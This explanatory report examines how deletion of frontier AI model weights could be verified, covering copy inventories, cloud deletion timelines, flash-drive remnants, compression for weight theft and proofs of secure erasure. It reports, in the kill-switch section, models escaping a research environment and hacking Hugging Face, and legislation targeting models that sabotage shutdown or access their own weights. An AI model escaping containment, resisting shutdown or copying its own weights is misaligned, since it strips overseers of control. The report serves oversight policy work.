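# Verifying the deletion of frontier AI model weights

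## What would it mean to verify that a model has been deleted?

Verifying that an AI model has been deleted means gathering enough evidence to convince someone with reason to doubt it that no usable copy survives anywhere. Two members of the US Congress have proposed a federal agency that would oversee the destruction of AI systems too dangerous to exist. Researchers working on international limits to AI have also begun to ask what evidence a country could show its rivals that it had given up a model. Both efforts face the same difficulty, because a trained model is a computer file and copies of it can exist in many places at once.

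### Weights and copies

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for limiting AI development worldwide, puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and the code to run them can run the model.

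Running a trained model (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a frontier model may need roughly 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Training is the slow and expensive step, and it produces the weights, so anyone who keeps the weights file keeps most of what the training budget paid for.

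The file is also small for what it contains. Barnett puts the weights of a top open model, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte in total. That is the size of a trillion weights at one byte each, and it fits on a portable drive. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, a speed some households have, and about thirteen minutes at ten gigabits per second. Closed models may be larger, but one ten times the size would still fit on a single large hard disk.

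Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, and every copy, including a copy of a copy, works exactly as well. A server's log may record that someone read the file, if logging was on and nobody has edited the log, but the file itself carries no mark. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because it spreads the weights over many chips and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at particular moments in training.

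### Correctness and completeness

Verification involves a prover, who claims that the weights are gone, and a verifier, who has to be convinced. Suppose a company, as prover, lists 40 copies of a model and destroys them all in front of witnesses. If the witnesses did their work well, they have established correctness, which means that the company's declaration is true and the 40 copies existed and no longer do. But an unlisted 41st copy could still exist, so the witnesses have not established completeness, which requires the list to include every copy.

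Checking correctness takes more than watching a machine shred 40 drives, because a drive full of random digits looks the same from outside as one that holds a copy of the model. Before the shredding, the witnesses would want to load what is on the drives and run it, or compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the fingerprint of the model the company had been using. If the company plans to wipe its drives and keep them, the witnesses also need some assurance that the wiping worked. These are real technical problems, but the verifier has access to the drives and can test them.

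Witnessing the destruction of every declared copy, however carefully it is done, does not show that the company declared them all. Another copy may be on a former engineer's laptop or in a forgotten backup. If an employee copied the weights without permission, the company could declare every copy it knows of in good faith and still miss one.

The two also differ in the kind of evidence they allow. A verifier can come close to certainty about a particular drive, but not about whether copies exist elsewhere. Finding a single unlisted copy would disprove the prover's claim that there are none. Each search that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the search was, but no number of such searches can rule one out.

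Missing a single copy of a model matters more than missing one of most other things that inspectors count. A company that hides one copy out of 41 still has the entire model, and at thirteen minutes a copy it could replace the other 40 within nine hours, whereas a country that hides one missile out of 41 keeps only about two percent of its missiles. The difficulty of accounting for every copy is the main reason Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier AI development, calls verifiable deletion unsolved.

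### Withdrawing, disabling and destroying

In ordinary talk, "shutting down" a model can mean several things, and they call for very different evidence.

A company withdraws a model from service when it stops using the model to answer users' requests. The weights stay on the company's servers, so it can restore the service quickly. Outsiders can check that a model has been withdrawn from public use by sending a request, but they can't see whether the company's own staff are still running it.

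Disabling a model goes further. Copies still exist, but nobody can run them, for example because the files are encrypted and the key is gone, or because the chips that could run them are switched off. The verifier can be confident only as long as the key stays lost or the chips stay off. The verifier also faces another form of the completeness problem, because destroying a key does not disable unencrypted copies, and switching off chips helps only if the verifier knows where the chips are.

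Destruction means that no copy remains, so the developer could recover the model only by retraining it. Of these outcomes, only destruction would be permanent, and verifying it requires accounting for every copy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down, all of which would withdraw the model without destroying it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It would cover companies that earn at least $500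 million a year from AI, and generally models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident. Such incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from a model's unintended conduct, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A company under an order would have to "preserve the model weights", together with the technical records of what the model did, probably because investigators will want to study the model and because the company can appeal. A kill switch in this sense does not delete the weights, and a company that deleted them would be breaking the order.

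### Who might demand deletion

The plainest demand for destruction so far is in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026 and introduced on September 23. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks (or could easily be modified to do so), or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system and create a cabinet-level agency that would, among other duties, "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence".

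The summary has only that one line on how the agency would do this. It doesn't specify a method, a standard of proof, or who would check the result. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats the line and adds nothing to it. Taken literally, supervision is a check on correctness, in which an official watches the listed copies being deleted. Someone would still have to find out whether the list was complete.

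The same agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This also requires deletion, because training a capability out of a model produces a new set of weights. The old set, which still has the capability, remains until someone deletes every copy.

The bill as introduced may reach further than its title suggests. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in Reason in November 2026, points out that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The word "possess" matters most for deletion, because a ban on possession covers even a file that nobody runs. Schlangen argues that the ban would catch today's models, since the bill's sponsors have said that current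 systems can automate research and hack into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the leading ones could still be covered. If Schlangen is right, developers would have to get rid of models they already hold, and those models were copied before anyone had a reason to count the copies.

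When the bill appeared, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was describing a narrower bill, aimed at AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could also lead to the same demand, though less obviously. The Sanders and Casar bill already sets such a threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's pause on advanced AI covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, starts immediately and ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

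A cap on training compute does not in itself require deletion. In the international regime Barnett describes, states prohibit training above a threshold but let existing models keep running, on the assumption that none is yet catastrophically dangerous. A government that doubted this assumption could also apply the cap to existing models that exceed it. The cap may also have to fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 10^24 after two years to keep limiting models to the same level of ability. A model lawfully trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would then exceed the cap. It would be weaker than a new model trained with the same compute, which is a fair reason to let the company keep it, but a rule based only on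 operations would treat both models the same.

### A company, or a rival state

A verifier's chances with the 41st copy depend a good deal on its power over the prover.

A regulator has a lot of power over a company inside its own borders. The AI Kill Switch Act is about shutdown, but a deletion order could use similar tools. Under the Act, the company would confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would then check by audit, telemetry (automatic readings from the company's systems), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary could also put people under oath, subpoena testimony and documents, and fine a company that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Sanders and Casar would add up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the corporate death penalty for firms.

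Telemetry can show that servers have stopped answering requests, but it cannot reveal a copy on a disconnected drive. A regulator's powers over individuals may be more useful, because a company cannot deliberately hide a copy unless at least one person knows about it and risks prison for the company's benefit. But the threat of prison deters only people who expect the regulator to find out, and it does not help with copies the company does not know it has.

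A state verifying deletion by a rival state has few of these tools. Its inspectors can go only where the agreement allows, and they cannot subpoena the other side's engineers. The rival government, which would conduct the search in a domestic case, may instead help hide copies, using its military data centres and intelligence services. Barnett expects access to sensitive sites to be a major obstacle, though he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

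In an agreement between rivals, each side has to prove its own deletions as well as verify the other's, and even a state that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it. Domestic supervision would not help much. An American official who watched a company destroy its copies might satisfy an American court, but China would have to consider the possibility that the US government had kept one.

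The Sanders and Casar bill involves both settings, since it would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. That week, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", while President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he remained opposed to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

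## Where do copies of a model's weights end up?

Whoever orders a deletion, the developer first has to work out which copies of the weights it holds. Copies build up at every stage of a model's life, mostly for routine reasons such as speed and protection against hardware failure. For example, a company might train a model with a trillion weights over 90 days, sell access to it for about a year and then retire it. In service, this model would take up one terabyte.

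### From training to retirement

No single chip can hold a model of this size during training, so engineers split it across a group of chips. To speed up training, they run many groups in parallel, each on different data. In one common arrangement, every group holds a full copy of the weights, and the groups exchange updates to keep their copies identical. If the run uses 16,000 chips and each group needs 250, there are 64 copies. These copies are stored in the chips' working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so they don't outlast the run for long.

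Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training so that a serious failure doesn't send the run back to the start. Such copies are needed because something often fails among thousands of chips. Saving one every four hours for 90 days produces 540 checkpoints. Each is several times larger than the finished model because it also contains the data the training program needs to resume. Software usually deletes most checkpoints as newer ones arrive, but engineers keep some for research or as starting points for other versions. A checkpoint from the last week may be almost as capable as the finished model, while one from the first week is far weaker, so an order to destroy "the model" would have to state which checkpoints count.

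Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This produces several candidate versions, which researchers copy to other machines for testing. Some copies are part of official test runs and sit on shared storage, while others end up in a researcher's own folder under a name only that researcher would recognize.

Once the developer starts selling access to the model, the number of copies jumps. A server with eight large chips can hold one copy, and a popular model needs hundreds or thousands of servers in several regions. Each server typically loads the weights from a master file in its region and may keep a copy on its own drive so it can restart quickly. Some of the servers belong to other companies. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly. Government customers may want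 the model on a network with no internet connection, in which case the developer hands over a copy and cannot monitor what happens to it.

When the developer retires the model, it switches the servers to a newer one. The old weights leave the chips' memory at once, but the files on the servers' drives stay until something overwrites them, and the master files stay until someone deletes them.

### What happens when someone deletes a file in a cloud

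Deleting a file on a laptop usually removes only the entry that points to it, and the data stay on the drive until the computer reuses the space. Large cloud providers delete data in a similar way across many more machines, and they add delays on purpose. Google Cloud describes its process in detail in a document last updated in May 2024.

After a customer requests deletion, Google aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the customer made a mistake. A developer would most likely keep weights in Google's Cloud Storage service. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* says that since March 2024 this service has kept deleted files recoverable for seven days by default, though customers can change the setting. A developer who deletes the weights in good faith but forgets about this setting leaves a copy that a colleague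 could restore for another week.

After the recovery period, the system starts logical deletion, marking the space as free and overwriting it over time. Google keeps several replicas of the data, which may be in different regions or on different continents, and has to delete each one this way. Rewriting large tables takes a lot of resources, so the clean-up runs at intervals. Deletion generally takes about two months from the request, which allows for two major rounds of clean-up. In Cloud Storage, Google also deletes the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable even before it is overwritten.

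Deleted data stays in backups longest. Google makes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots of its active systems, and each large snapshot usually holds many customers' data. Google lets old snapshots expire on a fixed schedule and then reuses the space. It commits to completing deletion, including from backups, within about 180 days of the request. A checkpoint that a developer deleted a week before an inspection could therefore remain in a backup for most of the following six months.

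Microsoft's limit is also 180 days, but it counts from the end of a subscription. According to Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle*, the company keeps a departing customer's data for 90 days so that the customer can extract them. Microsoft's terms for its business cloud services then give it another 90 days to delete everything, including cached and backup copies. For files that a current customer deletes from Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft gives a maximum of 30 days. If a customer requests faster deletion, Microsoft deletes all user data three days after the customer's administrator enters a special code.

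Amazon Web Services gives customers much of the control over when their data is permanently deleted. In S3, its main storage service, customers can turn on versioning, which keeps the old version of a file whenever someone replaces or deletes it. An ordinary delete request then only hides the file, and earlier versions remain until someone deletes each one or an expiry rule removes them. Customers can also lock a version for a fixed period, often to protect backups from ransomware. In the strictest mode, even the account's top administrator can't delete a locked version early without closing the account. A developer that had locked its checkpoints for five years might therefore have trouble obeying an order to destroy them sooner.

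These periods apply only to what the customer asked the provider to delete. If an engineer copied the weights to a second account, the provider has no reason to connect the two files and will store the second for as long as someone pays for it. The provider's own leftover copies are a smaller problem for a verifier, because they expire on a known schedule and the developer can't easily reach them. But the verifier has to take the provider's word for this, and the provider may have a stake in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

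### Data left on flash drives

Flash drives, which most AI servers use, are harder to wipe than magnetic disks. A flash chip can't write new data over old. It has to erase a whole block of cells first, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. The drive's controller therefore writes new data to fresh cells, updates an internal map and leaves the old data in place until it erases that block. Drives also contain spare cells that the computer can't address. A program that tries to overwrite a weights file may write to different cells and leave the original data intact.

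Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, measured the effect in 2011 by reading the chips inside flash drives directly. None of the methods they tried for overwriting a single file worked reliably. Overwriting the entire drive twice usually removed everything. The drives' built-in erase commands worked when manufacturers had implemented them correctly, but some had not. Many drives now encrypt everything they store, but their controllers still move data around in the same way.

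Google and Microsoft both follow guidelines for erasing data from NIST, the US standards agency. To prevent data on flash drives from being recovered in a laboratory, the guidelines call for using the drive's own sanitising command, erasing its internal encryption key or physically destroying it, rather than ordinary overwriting. Google Cloud crushes or shreds any drive that it cannot erase, and it tracks every piece of storage equipment by barcode from purchase to destruction. The tracking records might help a verifier more than the shredding does, because inspectors can check drives against a list, which is much harder to do with files.

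Any data left on a wiped flash drive is likely to be in fragments, which someone would need laboratory equipment to piece together. A developer that wanted to keep a model secretly could far more easily copy the whole model to another drive. The fragments matter most when the developer keeps its wiped drives, because it then has all the time it needs to recover the data.

### What one engineer deleted in Beijing

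A criminal case in Beijing gives some idea of how much data one person can delete and how much of it can be recovered. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), a report that first appeared in the newspaper of China's prosecutors, describes the case of an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang at a technology company. In the summer of 2024, the company told Wang's department, which made short dramas with AI, to move its files to a new server cluster. The department would then lose its right to use the old one.

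Wang's login to the old cluster still worked a month later. On September 3 he looked there for his department's folder and didn't find it. He opened the games department's folder instead and entered a command that deletes everything in a directory without asking for confirmation. He then went home, and the command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

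It erased 89 terabytes, including several of the company's own models for generating and rendering 3D graphics and their training data. Wang said he had believed the cluster was abandoned. Prosecutors used his chat messages to argue that he wanted space for a model he was secretly training on the company's chips for an outside contact. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, and his appeal failed in June 2026. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, also treats the deletion as intentional.

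The company recovered most of the data. The games department stopped all other work and spent nearly 20 days on the recovery, at a cost of more than 160,000 yuan in wages and 40,000 yuan in computing. 华龙网 doesn't report how the department did it. Backups may have helped, although prosecutors later advised the company to strengthen them. The company may also have recovered some files from the drives themselves, and the computing cost may mean that it had to regenerate others. Wang wasn't trying to prevent recovery, so the case is a poor guide to what a determined developer could destroy, but it shows that a company can lose its working files to a powerful delete command and have most of them back a month later.

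The forgotten login may matter more to a verifier than the deletion. Someone who can delete files with administrator privileges can almost always read them too, so Wang could probably have copied the games department's models. He would not have appeared on a list of people authorized to use the old cluster that September.

### How small a copy can be

The copies described so far are the same size as the original, but a copy can be much smaller. Lossless compression, which preserves every weight exactly, saves relatively little space. Cloudflare's *Unweight* reports a reduction of 15 to 22 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Lossy compression, which discards detail, shrinks the copy much more, particularly if the person hiding it is willing to repair it before use.

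Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a model's weights can be compressed and still be restored. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file only has to record which match to use. They repeated this up to four times on the remaining error. To restore the model, they rebuilt the approximate weights and trained them briefly. For Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, this training used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training.

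Models of this kind normally take 16 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits, the repaired Qwen2-1.5B scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. At 0.58 bits, the score fell to 48.4 percent. Brown and colleagues gave the same repair training to random weights, which scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would achieve, so the model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file. They describe the 1.15-bit version as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

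A larger model, Qwen2-7B, held up less well, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. At three bits it scored 65.5, no better than an existing compression method. The paper's largest reduction, 160-fold for the 70-billion-weight Llama-3-70B, is based on comparing the weights before and after compression, without full tests of what the model could still do. These weight comparisons suggest that bigger models are easier to compress, but the test scores support only reductions of roughly 5 to 14 times, with modest losses, on small models.

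At 1.15 bits per weight, the imaginary trillion-weight model would shrink to about 144 gigabytes. The smaller size makes little difference to someone who can walk out with a drive, but it helps someone who has to send the copy over a network unnoticed. Brown and colleagues estimate that strong compression could cut the time this takes from months to days.

Compression also makes a copy harder to find. A verifier might scan a company's storage for very large files or for files whose digital fingerprint matches the original's. A lossy compressed copy has a different fingerprint and may be no bigger than a folder of videos.

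### Copies kept on purpose

Some copies survive because someone has promised or been told to keep them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* notes that Anthropic regrets having to retire models and blames the cost of keeping many in service. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives reasons for caution about retirement, including research, the users who value a particular model and the possible welfare of the models.

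Under this policy, retiring a Claude model means keeping its weights. A legal order to delete them would presumably override that commitment. The archived copy would probably be among the easier ones to delete, because a company that plans to keep a file for decades has to know where it is.

The law can also require a company to keep data. Microsoft says in the same document that it deletes a former customer's data after 90 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. Parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve evidence. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. That order covered logs, but weights could also be evidence, for instance about whether a model had memorised an article. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require preservation,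 so a developer could face one order to destroy a model and another to keep it. If the two authorities agreed to place a sealed copy in a court's custody, one copy would still exist.

Military users may have the strongest reason to hold their own copies of the weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay". *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bans vendor kill switches. A contract could rule out a kill switch while the vendor kept the weights, but an agency that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to rely on a contract. Any such copy would be outside the developer's control, and probably on a site that a foreign inspector would struggle to enter.

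### A worked inventory

Suppose the developer retires the imaginary model today. It kept 20 of the model's 540 checkpoints and deleted the other 520, whose backups have long since expired. Researchers have 30 test copies, ten of them in personal folders. The model ran in six regions, each with 200 servers and one master file. Two of the regions belong to the developer and four to cloud partners. The developer delivered two copies to a government customer, which has made four more. It also put three copies in its own archive. The storage services hold two backups of each of the 59 stored files (the checkpoints, test copies, master files and archive copies). All these numbers are invented, but none is unrealistically high.

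| Where the copies are | Copies | Can the developer list them from its own records? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints kept after training | 20 | Yes |
| Test copies from official runs | 20 | Yes |
| Test copies in researchers' personal folders | 10 | No |
| Developer's own servers and master files | 402 | Yes |
| Cloud partners' servers and master files | 804 | Only with the partners' records |
| Backups made by storage services | 118 | Only with the services' records |
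| Copies delivered to the government customer | 2 | Yes |
| Copies the government customer made itself | 4 | No |
| Archive | 3 | Yes |
| **Total** | **1,383** | **447 yes, 922 with others' help, 14 no** |

The developer can list about a third of the copies on its own and almost all of them with its partners' help. The remaining 14 are one percent of the total, and any finished version among them would be enough to restore the model. Fewer copies would go unlisted if the developer kept better records, for example by logging every time someone read the weights and barring staff from saving them to personal folders. These measures would have to start before training, because the developer can't log earlier copying retroactively.

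Even perfect logs would miss some copies. Barnett points out that someone could extract weights from a chip through a side channel, by inferring them from physical signs such as the chip's power use, and that the developer could do this far more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware. No row of the table covers copies made this way or stolen copies.

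## Can a machine prove that its memory has been wiped?

The imaginary developer has 402 copies of its model on its own servers and in its regional master files. AI servers are expensive, so it would probably rather wipe and reuse those machines than shred them. But an inspector can't rely on a server's report that it is empty, because the developer controls the software that produces the report.

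A proof of secure erasure (PoSE) relies on the size of the memory instead. The verifier has the machine fill its memory with random data and then checks that the data is there. Random data can't be compressed, so if a machine has one terabyte of memory and holds a terabyte of the verifier's data, it has no room for a model. "Memory" here includes disks and anything else that can store data. Researchers first designed these proofs for cheap sensors that might carry malware, and engineers have since begun testing them on AI servers.

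### Filling the memory with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced a way for a device to prove that it has erased its memory. In the simplest protocol, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has memory. The device writes them over its old data and sends them back. If it kept 1,000 bits of old data, it would have no room for 1,000 of the random bits and would have to guess them, with a one in 2^1000 chance of success. A faster computer wouldn't improve those odds, which is why Perito and Tsudik call the security unconditional.

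Returning all the data is slow, so they also proposed a version in which the device sends back only a keyed hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if any bit of the data changes, and a keyed hash also depends on a separate number, the key. In this protocol, the last bits to arrive serve as the key, so the device has to store everything before it can compute the hash. If it had the key from the start, it could hash the data as it arrived and discard each piece, without ever clearing its memory. The security argument for this version is weaker. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) points out that the argument is informal and does not specify what properties the hash must have.

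Both versions assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device has a little read-only memory for the program that receives and returns the data. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a sensor, but a server has room for an extra drive, and one drive can hold a whole model. Inspectors would therefore have to open the server and check its parts before trusting the result.

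The device must also get no outside help during the test. Otherwise it could keep its old data and forward the random data to another machine, which would store it and work out the answer. Perito and Tsudik's remedy was to jam the radios of nearby devices. Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that attackers can get round jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. With a server, the verifier could unplug the network cables.

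### Sending a short seed instead

A sensor with a weak radio would struggle to receive a message as large as its memory. *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes a way to shorten the message. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the device computes new data to fill its memory. But a device could cheat by keeping the seed, leaving its old data in place and computing each piece of the new data only when the verifier asked for it. The new data therefore has to be quick to look up but slow to recompute.

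The protocol achieves this with a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each point has a label, which is a value that fits in one memory location. The device computes the label of point n by hashing the point's number together with the labels of all the points whose arrows lead into it:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is the hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the points with arrows into n, and ‖ joins values end to end. A point with no incoming arrows has the label H(n). Nobody can compute a label without first computing every label it depends on.

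How much memory a cheat could save depends on the shape of the graph. If the graph were a simple chain, with each label computed from the one before, a cheat could store every hundredth label, which would free 99 percent of the memory, and rebuild any missing label with at most 99 hashes. Better graphs have so many crossing paths that recovering a discarded label takes a long series of hashes, whichever labels the cheat kept. Cryptographers prove this with a puzzle called a pebbling game. Each pebble stands for a stored label, and a player may place one on a point only if all the points leading into it already have pebbles. The proof shows that a player with too few pebbles can't finish, or needs a great many moves.

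In the protocol of Dziembowski and colleagues, the shorter message requires computation that grows with the square of the memory, so doubling the memory quadruples the work. Karvelas and Kiayias (2014), in *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed a protocol whose computation grows only slightly faster than the memory. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, however, it provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On a server with 16 terabytes of memory and disk, only half a terabyte would be provably erased, and the rest could hold 15 copies of the trillion-weight model. Both protocols also assume that the device gets no outside help.

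### Timing the answers

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, showed that a verifier can check erasure even when the device has an accomplice, as long as the accomplice is far enough away. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier sends a series of challenges, each requesting the contents of one randomly chosen memory location, and times the answers. An honest device only has to look up the value, but a device that has to consult a distant accomplice misses the deadline because the signal takes too long to travel there and back. The security proof holds even if the accomplice gives unlimited help between challenges.

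The deadline also has to stop a cheat from recomputing labels on the spot. Let q be the number of hashes the cheat can compute before the deadline, and let γ (gamma) be the smallest number of hashes it takes to recompute a label the cheat has discarded. The protocol is secure only if

q < γ

Bursuc and colleagues designed a family of graphs that guarantees a chosen γ. If a device that should hold m labels stores only s of them, then whichever labels it keeps, at least m − s of those the verifier might ask for can be recomputed only through a chain of γ or more hashes. Each hash in the chain needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up. The device can also compute the labels in place, writing new ones over old ones, so it needs hardly any working space that the verifier would have to leave unchecked.

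A cheating device that stores s of the m labels therefore passes one challenge with probability at most s/m, and r challenges with probability at most (s/m)^r, ignoring a negligible chance of lucky guesses. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory that hides 6 kilobytes of malware. It passes each challenge with probability 0.94, so its chance of passing 112 challenges in a row is about one in a thousand.

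A model is much larger, but a server also has much more memory. A cheat that kept a one-terabyte model on a 16-terabyte server would have to discard a sixteenth of the labels, and about 108 challenges would reduce its chance of passing to one in a thousand. If the model were compressed to 144 gigabytes, the verifier would need about 765 challenges. These would take less than a second in total if each had to be answered within a thousandth of a second.

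These figures assume a cheat that never guesses in its hashing or its answers. Bursuc and colleagues also prove a bound for an unrestricted cheat, but it is looser and weakens as the memory grows. In effect, each 256-bit label counts as only 256 − log₂ m − log₂ q bits. For a 16-terabyte server and a q of about 40,000, that is about 202 bits, so the bound gives no guarantee unless the cheat hides more than about 21 percent of the memory, or 3.4 terabytes, which is enough space for three copies of the model. Bursuc and colleagues don't describe an attack that exploits this gap, and they consider the restricted cheat plausible, but they leave closing the gap to future work.

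They also adapted Perito and Tsudik's approach of sending all the random data by adding timed challenges. With blocks of the same size, the gap in that proof is only about 0.4 percent of the memory. On a 16-terabyte server, that is about 62 gigabytes, which is too little to hold even the compressed copy.

### Tests on microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and colleagues made the first direct comparison of these protocols on real devices. They programmed seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, small chips of the kind found in sensors and household devices, while a laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The F5529 has no special circuits for cryptography, the FR5994 has some for encryption, and the faster CC2652 can also compute hashes in hardware. Besides the protocols described above, they tested one from *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*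 (Karame and Li, 2015), designed to reduce the time and energy that erasure takes. The table gives the total time for each protocol with the fastest hash function available.

| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Allows for a distant accomplice? | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
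| Karame and Li | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | All | No | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, one graph | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, many small graphs | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

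The 90 percent figure is for 71 challenges and a one in a thousand chance of missing a cheat. Reaching 99 percent would take hundreds of challenges, which Gil-Pons and colleagues considered too slow for these devices.

No protocol was fastest on every chip. On the two slower chips, sending all the data was faster than having the chip compute it. On the CC2652, sending the data took more than 20 seconds because the chip's newer version of Bluetooth adds a lot of overhead to each message. Its hashing circuits, however, made some of the graph protocols very fast. The hash function mattered just as much. Filling 8 kilobytes of the CC2652 with the single-graph protocol of Bursuc and colleagues took 2.1 seconds with the built-in circuits and 60 seconds with Ascon, a function designed for small devices.

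The protocol of Dziembowski and colleagues did surprisingly well, but only because the memories were so small. Its work grows with the square of the memory size. Part of an AI server could plausibly have 130 gibibytes of memory (GiB; one is about 1.07 billion bytes). Going from 8 kilobytes to that amount multiplies the memory by about 17 million and the work by about 290 trillion, which rules the protocol out for AI hardware.

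The experiments also stopped well short of wiping a whole device. Gil-Pons and colleagues erased a fixed block of 2 to 8 kilobytes, which on the CC2652 is about 2 percent of the memory, because larger blocks risked overwriting data that the running program needed. They say their programs would need adapting before real use.

### Tests on AI servers

In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes experiments that Amodo Design, an engineering firm, ran in 2026 on a server with Nvidia H200 AI chips. The firm sees wiping as part of a system for checking that a data centre has declared all its work, but the same test could be used after a deletion order.

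The first obstacle was the operating system, which normally controls where a program's data is physically stored. It gives programs virtual addresses and moves some of their data to disk when memory runs short, so a program could appear to fill the memory when it hadn't. To get around this, Amodo built a stripped-down version of Linux and ran the erasure program inside its core. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. Whenever the engineers misjudged which memory the program had to leave alone, the program stopped or the whole computer crashed.

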